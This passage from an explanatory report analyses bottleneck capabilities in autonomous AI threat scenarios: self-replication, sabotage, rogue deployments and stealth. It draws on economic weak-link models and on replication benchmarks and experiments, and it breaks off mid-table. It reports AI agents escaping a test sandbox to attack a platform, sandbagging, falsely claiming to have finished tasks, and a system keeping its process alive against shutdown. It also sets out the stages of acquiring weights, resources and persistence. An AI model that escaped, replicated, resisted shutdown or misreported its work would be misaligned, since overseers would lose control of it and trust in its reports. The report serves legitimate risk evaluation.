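# Bottleneck capabilities in autonomous AI threat scenarios

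## What is a bottleneck capability in an autonomous threat scenario?

A bottleneck capability is a capability that an AI must have for a given scenario to succeed, however good it is at everything else. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI apply the idea to autonomous threat scenarios, in which an AI system causes large-scale harm without a person directing it. It is hard to judge whether an AI could complete all the many steps in such a scenario, and nobody can safely test this by running the whole scenario, so evaluators often look for a single step that the AI cannot do.

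Three candidates come up repeatedly: reliability over long tasks, recovery from errors, and adaptation to new situations. Recovery matters because some errors are unrecoverable, meaning that they end the attempt because they can't be undone or because they alert defenders. Recent assessments add strategic judgment and stealth, the ability to act without leaving evidence that overseers would notice.

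### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. Software called a scaffold turns the model into an AI agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The agent can then run programs, open web pages, edit files and send messages to carry out a task.

The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record of the work so far and sends the record back to the model, which replies with the next command. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished, or the time or money runs out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the scaffold also keeps notes that the model rereads. Some scaffolds start more copies of the model and divide the work among them.

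In this way, a system that produces a few paragraphs at a time can work for hours or days. The usual measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

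Capability here means what the model and its scaffold can do together, so a better scaffold can remove a bottleneck without any change to the model.

### Replication and sabotage

Evaluators describe a scenario as a threat model, which is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen and what each step requires. Threat models for autonomous AI fall roughly into two families.

In one autonomous threat scenario, called autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), an AI escapes human control, acquires resources, runs copies of itself and copes with new obstacles without human help. An agent might earn or steal money, rent computers with it, install its own weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that make up a model) on them and keep running there. If a provider closed its account, it would look for another. No single step has to be catastrophic, but people might struggle to switch off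 a population of such agents, which could then do other harm. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, expected the consequences to be wide-reaching and hard to foresee.

Sabotage means misaligned autonomous actions by an AI that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, where "misaligned" means contrary to what the developer intended. AI companies use agents for much of their own engineering, and such an agent could, for example, distort the results of a safety study or leave a weakness in a system that later models depend on. It would not need to escape, because it could do this during its ordinary work with access the company had given it. The damage might not be discovered until months later. This family of scenarios therefore depends heavily on stealth.

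A rogue deployment is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term to sort catastrophes by whether they involve one. An agent that secretly sabotages its assigned task, for example, is not a rogue deployment. A rogue deployment can be external, with stolen weights running outside the AI company, or internal, on the company's own computers.

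News coverage of "rogue AI" tends to conflate several kinds of event, which Sourbut (2026) distinguishes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system. Breaking out means leaving an environment built to contain the agent, usually a sandbox (a set of computers isolated for testing). Both happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models working on a hacking challenge left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026). About 700 agents took part in the intrusion, according to Senate testimony reported by Liu (2026) in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

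A lasting escape would be much harder. The agents would have to copy their weights onto machines that the developer does not control and keep running there while people tried to stop them. An agent that has only broken out of a test still runs on its developer's hardware, and the developer can turn it off. Sourbut considers both full escape and infiltration by an AI insider hypothetical, though perhaps not far away.

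### Necessary and sufficient

Suppose a caterer has agreed to serve a wedding dinner in a village forty miles away. She has to plan the menu, buy the food, cook it, drive it to the hall and serve it. She is a superb cook but cannot drive. Driving is her bottleneck, because no improvement in her cooking will get the dinner to the hall. Learning to drive would not guarantee that the guests eat, since the van may break down or the sauce may split. And if her brother has a licence and is free that day, her own driving was never a bottleneck.

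A bottleneck capability is necessary for a threat scenario but far from sufficient. This makes it useful for a rule-out test, an evaluation in which the AI's failure is evidence that the scenario is beyond its reach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among the large AI developers, calls this a "bottleneck assessment". Experts name a skill they think the scenario requires, and testers measure whether the model has it. If the model lacks the skill, the developer can conclude that the risk is low even before adding safeguards. If the model has it, one obstacle is gone, and the developer may add precautionary safeguards or simulate a larger part of the scenario.

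Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, applied the same reasoning to his proposed "limit evals", the hardest evaluations of a dangerous capability that developers could, in principle, run and use for key decisions. Tests that are easier to run could then cover the prerequisites, and a poor result on one would be evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that passed even the limit eval might still lack it, because success in a controlled environment does not guarantee success outside it. But Karnofsky thought developers should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it, because they would have no practical test left to rule it out.

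A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the threat really requires that capability, and experts can be wrong about that. In a biology example from the Frontier Model Forum, a model that fails a test of devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Two models that each have a skill the other lacks may also be able to carry out a threat together. Most of the Forum's examples concern people misusing a model, where the person can supply what the model lacks. An agent acting alone should find it harder to fill its gaps, although one with money could hire people.

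The failure also has to be genuine. Testers use elicitation, such as better prompts, better tools or extra training, to draw out a model's best performance. If they do too little of it, they record a weakness that someone else will later remove, and the Forum warns that a model may fail with today's tools and pass with later ones. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation, is worse for testers because the resulting low score can't be used to rule out a threat.

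### The uneven capability profile

People's skills tend to be correlated. An engineer who can rebuild a large program from scratch can usually also keep a secret and notice when a colleague has become suspicious. AI systems, by contrast, have an uneven capability profile, meaning that they far exceed people at some tasks and fall short of them at others.

The most relevant contrast for autonomous scenarios comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises tests of the most capable internal models at four companies early that year. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. On the MirrorCode benchmark, they recreated complex programs without access to the source code. But they did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do. Models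 have improved since, so the gap may well be a different size now.

A single score for how capable an AI is would hide all this. Suppose a scenario has six steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent succeeds at five of them 99% of the time and at the sixth 2% of the time. Its average success rate is about 83%, but its chance of completing the scenario is at most 2%, because the whole cannot succeed more often than its least likely step. An agent that succeeds at every step 83% of the time has about the same average, but if the steps are independent, it completes the scenario about one time in three (0.83⁶ ≈ 0.33).

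The score is just as poor a guide to changes in danger. If the first agent's weak step improves from 2% to 90%, its average rises by about 15 points, while its chance of completing the scenario rises from about 2% to about 86%. These figures are only illustrative, because real scenarios allow retries and detours. But they show how a modest rise in a benchmark score could accompany a very large increase in danger, or none, depending on which skill improved.

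### Means, motive and opportunity

Whether an AI could carry out a scenario is a separate question from whether it would try and whether its environment would allow it. Detectives call these means, motive and opportunity. Means are the AI's capabilities. Motive is whatever in its training or instructions would lead it to try. Opportunity covers the tools, accounts and permissions it has, and how closely anyone is watching. METR divided its 2026 assessment in nearly the same way, into capabilities, alignment, and monitoring and safeguards.

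Evidence about motive is mixed. METR found that when tasks were hard, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. However, it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face intrusion prompted a similar argument about the agents' motives. "Was this really running amok? No," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told Scientific American, which described the agent as pursuing its test objective far beyond what the researchers intended. That disagreement hardly matters for assessing the agents' means, since they got in whatever their motive.

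Means and opportunity are harder to separate, because how much stealth an agent needs depends on who is looking. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active investigation or sustain it against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents' skills are the same in each case, but stealth is a bottleneck only when someone is investigating. Calling a capability a bottleneck therefore makes little sense without specifying the threat model, including the defenders. This report covers capability, and discusses motive and safeguards only where they change what a scenario requires.

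### From the ARA threshold to the risk reports

The idea developed in 2023 from work on replication. ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, was testing models in partnership with Anthropic and OpenAI and wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities. In its first public report, which it regarded as a pilot study, Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents, tested them on 12 tasks relevant to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), and found that they could complete only the easiest tasks.

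They proposed measuring and forecasting ARA because once a system can sustain itself, it is much harder to put limits on what else it might do. An agent could meet the threshold without being able to escape, because the threshold concerned how it would fare if it already had its own weights, a computer and some starting money. This assumption made laboratory testing feasible. It was also cautious, since it credited the agent with a step it might have failed.

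In late 2023, AI companies began to publish frameworks built on capability thresholds, with commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place". By December 2024, Karnofsky counted three relatively detailed ones, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. His own six candidate thresholds did not include replication. For autonomy, he chose the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, because he thought one threshold can sometimes stand in for several related risks.

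Attention then moved towards agents already working inside AI companies. In late 2025, METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set out the aim of assessing near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry, and developers were starting to publish risk reports on what their own models might do unsupervised. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, based on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

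Outside scrutiny of the developers' own reports can be much more limited. One example is the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), which METR published that October. The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it redacted nothing.

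## Does a catastrophe need broad competence or a few strong skills?

The answer depends on how the skills in a scenario combine. An agent may have to succeed at every step, its weakest skill may limit the whole attempt, or it may need only one of several methods to work. The same agent can be harmless in one case and dangerous in another. Economists worked out much of the mathematics long before language models existed, while studying similar problems in factories and poor countries.

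### When every step has to succeed

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around failures like this. A product passes through n tasks. The worker at each task has a quality q, the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's efforts on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or someone who always costs it 5% of its value. Kremer multiplied the qualities together. Leaving out the term for capital, expected output is

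y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is the output per worker when everyone performs perfectly.

In a threat scenario where each step either works or fails, the same idea gives the chance of completing the whole:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a scenario has five required steps and an agent's probabilities of success at them are 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, its chance of completing all five is about 7%. Raising the last probability to 0.5 increases that chance to about 37%. Making success certain at one of the 0.9 steps instead increases it to only 8%, and making success certain at all four strong steps increases it to 10%.

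Improving one step raises the overall probability of success by the size of the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of all the other steps. For the weak step, the other probabilities multiply to 0.73, so each percentage point gained there adds about 0.73 points to the total. For a step at 0.95, they multiply to 0.077, so each point gained adds only about 0.08 points.

Kremer used this property to explain why skilled workers end up in the same firms, because a firm whose other staff rarely make mistakes has the most to gain from filling the last post with someone equally good. For an AI, it means that the better the strong skills get, the more an improvement in the weak one raises the chance of success. Lifting the fifth step from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 29 percentage points with the four strong steps at their current levels, but would add only 2.5 if those steps were at 0.5 each.

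The order of the steps affects how much work a failure wastes, but not the product. In a variant of Kremer's model, workers perform the tasks in sequence and can throw out a defective item before anyone does more work on it. His example is Rembrandt's studio, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands if their work was acceptable. The best workers belong at the end, because a mistake there destroys the most work. An agent that fails early may likewise be able to start again without losing much work, if nobody noticed.

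### Weak links and superstars

Multiplication is only one way for skills to combine. In *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, Jones (2010) argues that the richest countries have incomes more than 50 times those of the poorest partly because production needs many things at once. Instructions for making socks are of little use to a firm that can't import knitting machines, get spare parts or rely on the electricity supply.

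Jones put the possibilities into one formula. He wrote it for a continuum of inputs. For n skills with scores z₁ to zₙ, it becomes

Y = [(z₁^η + z₂^η + … + zₙ^η) / n]^(1/η)

The parameter η (eta) determines how far a strong skill can make up for a weak one. At η = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As η falls, the weakest skills count for more, and in the limit only the weakest matters. As η rises, the strongest skills count for more, and in the limit the result equals the highest score. Jones calls this last case a "superstar" production function.

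Here are the five numbers from the earlier example, now treated as skill scores:

| How the skills combine | η | Result | With the weak skill at 0.5 | With one 0.9 skill at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest skill decides | +∞ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary average | 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Weakest skill decides | −∞ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

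The agent is the same in every row, so whether it needs broad competence depends on which row describes the task. Different parts of one scenario may belong in different rows. A secret operation is near the bottom of the table because it is only about as secret as its most careless action. Searching for one flaw in a large program belongs near the top, since one success is enough.

Economic growth seems to be limited mostly by its weakest links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects the large gains from AI to come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

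He also argues that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner. If society is a chain, damaging one link can be very harmful, and an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could do substantial harm by helping a bad actor hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The attacker's plan is also a chain, and every step must succeed, but the attacker can choose which of the target's links to try to break. If a system has twenty essential parts and each has a 98% chance of withstanding an attack, the chance that at least one fails is about one in three.

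This argument applies only partly to an agent acting alone, because in Jones's example a human attacker fills the AI's gaps. Rich economies can also often work around a broken link, as Jones's earlier paper stresses, so breaking one does not always bring down the whole economy.

### A second route

In the example with five required steps, the agent had a 7% chance of completing the scenario. Suppose it finds another way past the fifth step that works 80% of the time, such as paying someone to do what it can't do itself. If the two routes fail independently and the agent can try both, it gets stuck only when both fail, so its chance of getting past the step is 1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.82. Its chance of completing the scenario rises from 7% to 60%, although none of its own skills has improved.

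The weak skill is also barely a bottleneck now. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 used to multiply the chance of success by five, but now it only raises the total from 60% to 66%. Perfecting one of the 0.9 steps raises it slightly more, to 67%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the second route and keeps measuring the weak skill would still report a reassuring result.

This assumes that failing on one route leaves the other open. If a failure alerts defenders and ends the attempt, an agent that tries its own weak skill first still has only a 7% chance of success, while one that starts with the better route has a 58% chance. So the agent also needs the judgment to pick the better route first.

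Jones similarly argues that firms in rich countries have enough substitutes that a missing input seldom stops them, while in poor countries any one of several problems can doom a project. An agent with money, permissions and internet access is in a similar position to a firm in a rich country, but its weak links matter again if it is confined to a sandbox.

### When the steps depend on one another

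Kremer assumed that different workers make mistakes independently, and the 7% figure rests on the same assumption. Without it, the five success rates give only a range for the agent's chance of completing the scenario. The chance is highest, at 10%, if the agent succeeds at every other step whenever it succeeds at its weakest one. It is lowest if the failures overlap as little as possible. The failure rates add up to 120% (5 + 5 + 10 + 10 + 90), so every attempt could include at least one failure, and the chance could be zero. Once the success rate on the weakest step improves to 0.5, the range is 20% to 50%, and the chance is 37% if failures are independent.

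Dependence between steps can raise or lower the overall chance of success. A model that understands its situation well will probably do better at several steps, which raises it. But a clumsy early step may alert defenders and make every later step harder. Multiplying the steps' chances of success still gives the exact answer if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded, in the way this agent would have carried them out. A laboratory test that starts each task afresh doesn't measure those conditional chances.

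Alternative routes can also share a dependency. For example, two ways of getting computing power are hardly separate if both rely on the same bank account.

### What can stand in for a missing skill

In Kremer's model, quantity can't substitute for quality within a production chain, so two mediocre chefs can't replace one good one. AI agents can sometimes get around this limit because they are easy to copy and a scaffold can keep the best result. This works when the agent can check an answer before acting on it. If each of a hundred copies has an independent 5% chance of finding a flaw in a program, at least one will almost certainly find it.

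Extra copies make a search more likely to succeed because only one has to find the answer, but they make stealth harder because every copy has to stay unnoticed. If each of those hundred copies has a 99% chance of staying unnoticed, and their chances are independent, the whole group stays unnoticed only 37% of the time. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots, so a hundred of them may be much less useful than a hundred independent tries.

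More computing power has similar limits. It allows an agent to run more copies of itself and deliberate longer, which helps most where the agent can recognise a good answer. An agent that misjudges what its overseers will find suspicious may still misjudge it after deliberating longer.

A tool can replace a skill when the task is standard, as a calculator replaces mental arithmetic. It can also help with tasks it doesn't perform. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better. An agent that hands its routine work to tools could likewise concentrate its effort on its bottleneck, and assessing each skill separately would miss this gain.

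An agent with money could also buy a service or hire someone to do what it can't do well, and a willing accomplice could supply a physical presence or knowledge of local institutions. But getting help adds steps, because the agent has to find the person, explain the job and keep them from becoming suspicious. If it manages each of these 80% of the time, all three succeed about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). In the running example, relying on this help instead of a skill at 0.1 raises the total to about 37%.

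An AI agent can also hand work to people more easily when the steps it does badly are consecutive. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which firms give some steps of a job to AI. It found that the steps done by AI tend to be consecutive, and that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. An agent that does every other step badly would presumably have the same trouble delegating those steps to people.

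An outstanding skill can make another unnecessary if it lets the agent skip a step. An agent good enough at breaking into computers might steal an improved model, so it wouldn't need the research skill to build one. An AI company may also give its agents the same access as an employee, in which case they wouldn't need to break in. Programming skill helps with the steps around hiding a program, but no amount of it will hide the program from an investigator who already knows where to look.

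### Does ruling out replication rule out danger?

If serious scenarios shared a prerequisite capability, evaluators could test for it alone. Some researchers have treated autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as such a prerequisite, and others have treated it as a danger in itself. Segerie (2024) took the second view in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. He argued that an AI able to fund itself, hide and resist shutdown would be practically impossible to remove, and he put a 60% probability on this starting an irreversible, gradual loss of control. He was much less worried about copying alone, and expected early versions that could not fully adapt to be "very dumb" and perhaps easy enough to stop.

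The AI researcher Richard Ngo took the opposite view in a reply to Segerie's post. He argued that agents on the fringes of society would have to fight off constant efforts to find them. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and if they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would have to fool law enforcement. He thought a superintelligence could do all this, but for AIs of roughly human ability he was more concerned about scenarios that subvert important human institutions, since people would be giving millions of other AIs sensitive work in the meantime. He added that researchers originally introduced ARA as a benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers and is easier to measure.

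Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed in the same discussion that ARA was not very compelling as a threat on its own, but thought that ruling it out was a fairly natural way to rule out most of the relatively direct danger. He argued that an AI capable of ARA would need only a moderately strong ability to improve itself for the situation to look scary. Ngo accepted that ruling out ARA excludes most danger, but said this was only because ARA is such a low bar. He thought most people could do tasks like buying computing power, whereas the more plausible threats involve expert or superhuman hacking. Greenblatt guessed that ARA takes the skill of a decent but not amazing software engineer, and Ngo conceded that this was probably right.

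Both thought that an AI's failure at ARA is reassuring, and they differed mainly over how alarming a success would be. An easy test is useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because an agent that fails it would probably fail a harder one. But passing it is little evidence that the agent could do anything worse.

A poor result on an ARA test is also limited evidence of safety, because it can't rule out sabotage. As Greenblatt himself pointed out, an AI that could not survive on its own might still cause serious problems with the access its developer gives it.

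### Do capabilities rise together?

A more general reason to doubt that separate bottlenecks matter is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If a single underlying ability drives all these scores, a model strong enough for most steps of a scenario will soon be strong enough for the rest, and evaluators could track one overall score.

The statistical evidence for a common factor is strong. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how different benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73, and it is nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks rank a given pair of models in the same order roughly three times in four.

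Other researchers have looked for a single quantity that explains as much of the variation in scores as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* found one that accounts for 75% of it across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

The full analysis, in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) put the share at 79% for a snapshot of frontier models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs were positively correlated, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

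Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that METR's time-horizon results range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way. Correlations may be weaker among models released within a few months of each other, which is the comparison that matters when a developer is making decisions about its latest model. The frontier snapshot result suggests that differences between old and new models do not fully explain the common factor.

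In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the common factor, or largest component, explains only about half the variation in scores across a mix of benchmarks that includes vision and computer use. A second, much weaker component separates models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end and several OpenAI models were at the other. The second component was only borderline significant, and the models are now several generations old, but the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus at the time.

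Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world.

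The correlations mildly support Greenblatt's position. They make it more likely that an AI capable of something worse than ARA could also manage ARA, but a correlation of 0.73 leaves room for many exceptions, and a rule-out test fails on those exceptions. The correlations don't settle Ngo's claim that serious scenarios need expert skill, because that claim is about how much skill a scenario requires, and correlations only compare models with one another.

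The same limitation undermines the case for ignoring bottlenecks. Suppose four successive models succeed at programming tasks 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, and at hiding their tracks 2%, 4%, 6% and 8% of the time. The two skills have a rank correlation of 1, yet the newest model still fails to hide its tracks 92% of the time. Skills can improve together while one remains much weaker than the other. A strong correlation would, however, help to predict from the overall score when the weak skill will become good enough.

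Even that forecast would be shaky for the skills that matter most here. The benchmarks in these studies mostly cover mathematics, programming, reasoning and office-style computer work, and few, if any, test whether an agent can deceive an investigator. Customers don't ask for that skill either. In a contingent world, it would lag behind unless it were a by-product of something they do ask for, such as defending computer networks. It would improve along with everything else in a deep world, without anyone training for it.

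## Which steps of autonomous replication are the hardest?

The hardest steps in autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) are probably those where someone is trying to stop the agent. It may have to take weights that a developer guards, and it must keep its copies running once people start looking for them. Installing and starting a copy used to be a serious obstacle, but in 2026 the best model in one test succeeded in about four out of five attempts, on machines without real defences.

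### The stages

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai et al., 2025) compares several published threat models. METR's 2023 version runs from making money to installing copies and adapting when a strategy fails. Google DeepMind's version puts similar stages in a loop, since copies can earn money to pay for more copies. OpenAI's highest risk level covered a model that could survive and replicate profitably with minimal human instruction, as well as one that could steal its own weights despite existing security. Anthropic put more emphasis on attacking computers and deceiving people.

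An agent first needs a copy of its own weights. If the developer keeps them secret, the agent must be able to defeat computer security to copy itself. This obstacle doesn't exist when anyone can download the weights. An agent that can't get its own weights might install a downloadable model instead, but the copies would then have that model's abilities and possibly different aims.

Getting money and computing power takes skill with websites and payment systems, and some ability to persuade people or pass identity checks. An agent that fails to earn money one way can try another. It may not need money at all if it breaks into other people's computers, but this takes hacking skill and gives the owners a reason to look for the agent.

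Running a copy requires system administration skills. The agent has to move very large files, install missing software, start the model and its scaffold, and check that the copy responds. Every version of the scenario includes this stage, so an agent that could never complete it could not replicate. But a single failed attempt may only delay the agent, which can try again if nobody noticed.

To persist, the agent has to keep copies running while computer owners, hosting companies and the authorities try to remove them. This takes stealth, judgment about what defenders will do next, and enough adaptability to move when a host shuts it out. Losing one copy doesn't end the scenario if others remain, but a mistake that exposes all of them could.

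To grow, an agent must repeat these stages at scale. DeepMind's loop also includes self-improvement, which requires research skill. An agent without that skill could still spread, but it would do less harm because newer models would gradually surpass it.

### METR's rogue replication analysis

METR examined the later stages in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) and found no decisive barrier to large-scale growth. That would matter because, according to a passage Pan and colleagues quote, the harm misaligned agents can do is limited while people can easily catch them and shut them down, and the ability to replicate raises that limit.

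No single step is likely to stop an agent from replicating, because most steps can be completed in more than one way. An agent that can't open a bank account may be able to use cryptocurrency, and one that can't rent computers may be able to break into them.

METR nevertheless gave replication a lower priority as a threshold for evaluations, and so did developers. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) trace the change in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the capabilities that can hold up a release to a research category. Richard Ngo's doubts about rogue agents on the fringes of society also support giving replication a lower priority.

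General autonomy is easier to track, and METR measures it mainly by time horizon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take weeks. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Air and colleagues cite a METR estimate that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about 30 hours, or nearly four working days, by November 2026.

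The best models are now much closer to the threshold, though probably still short of it. The comparison is rough because most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon involve software. An agent could do very well on these tasks and still fail an identity check or attract attention on its first day.

### RepliBench

*RepliBench*, introduced in 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests the stages separately with 65 tasks in 20 families. To choose the tasks, the researchers adapted fault tree analysis, which engineers use to study accidents. They started with autonomous replication, broke it into requirements, and kept dividing those until each was small enough to test.

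The benchmark divides replication into four domains: obtaining weights, obtaining resources, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there. In one task family, the agent signs up for an account with a cloud provider. In another, it tries to extract weights protected by security measures of varying strength. A third tests whether the agent can deploy copies of itself across a network and whether each copy can do the same. All tasks run in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

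The main score was pass@10, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This is a generous measure. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability p of success, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

and an agent needs a success rate of only about 7% per attempt to reach 50%. That is a sensible way to score a task like renting a computer, where a failed attempt costs little. It is much less informative about stealth, because an agent that alerts defenders on its first attempt may not get nine more.

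AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. Models did well where the interface was clear, such as on cloud providers' websites and in cryptocurrency transactions. They also sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money.

Every model struggled with a bank-style identity check. AISI expected this to change soon because better image generators had come out after the tests. Models also had trouble getting past realistic protections on model weights and setting up robust, lasting deployments from scratch.

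Some failures may have had causes other than a lack of skill. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks when they had done nothing, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

AISI tested the component steps so that a model's failure on one could rule out autonomous replication. It did not claim that a model able to do every step could complete the whole chain. It also wanted end-to-end tests with realistic security, but these were hard to build because real systems are complex.

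AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 families. The success rate rose from below 5% for the best model in early 2023 to over 60% for two frontier models by the summer of 2025. The top five models were still best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without detection.

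Those figures cover models released up to October 2025, so they are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The most useful result is probably the order of difficulty, though the place of installing copies in that order has since changed.

### The Fudan experiments

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the copying stage from beginning to end. They combined 32 language models with a scaffold that let each model run commands and prompted it to plan three steps ahead. All the models had downloadable weights, so a copy would not stop working if a company turned off its servers.

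Each system ran in a container, a lightweight virtual machine. The researchers told it to replicate itself in a second container and gave it the login details it needed to request one. They didn't tell it how to make the copy, and they left some necessary software off the list of requirements so the system would have to notice the omission. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and its scaffold were both running and responding within the time limit (40 minutes for smaller models and two hours for larger ones).

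Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts, although some passages in the paper give the number as nine. The two best systems each succeeded seven times. A system with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded three times. Models with higher scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark, tended to replicate more often (correlation 0.69).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models, which generally ranked above the ones in this study, could complete few replication tasks. Pan and colleagues concluded that the companies had drawn out too little of their models' ability. This is plausible, because scaffolds made a large difference at the time. AISI reported that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40% compared with simple ones.

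But the tasks also differed. One of OpenAI's tasks involved a web server that checked users' credentials through the Bitcoin network. When OpenAI inspected seemingly successful attempts, it found that the model had left out major parts without saying so, for instance by using an easier model than the one specified. The Fudan group didn't run its systems on the companies' tasks, and it couldn't run its own test on the companies' models because their weights were secret. The gap in results could therefore come from better elicitation, an easier task or both.

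A more serious objection is that copying local files on request skips most of the hard stages. The weights and start-up scripts were already in the system's own folders, the target machine was available on request, and nobody tried to prevent the copy. Pan and colleagues replied that researchers usually treat resource acquisition as a separate ability, and that people may give agents access to other devices anyway. That is a reasonable defence of their definition, but the experiment still tested only one stage. The evidence for that stage is strong, since models from 2024 could do something that many people thought models could not yet do.

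The researchers also tested one system in harder trials. When the target machine lacked software or disk space, the system installed what it needed and deleted files to make room. When told to prevent its process from being killed, it set up a background program that restarted the process after the researchers stopped it. An owner could still have turned off the machine, so this trial is only weak evidence that the system could persist. The trials with missing software are better evidence that it could adapt.

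### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, included a step that the Fudan experiments had left out, which was breaking into another machine. Their agents had to find a flaw in a simple web application on another machine, take control of that machine and install a working model there. The Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5, a downloadable model.

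Three generations of Claude Opus got stuck at different points. The table gives the share of attempts that reached each stage, excluding those where the model refused the task.

| Model | Released | Controlled the target | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy responded |
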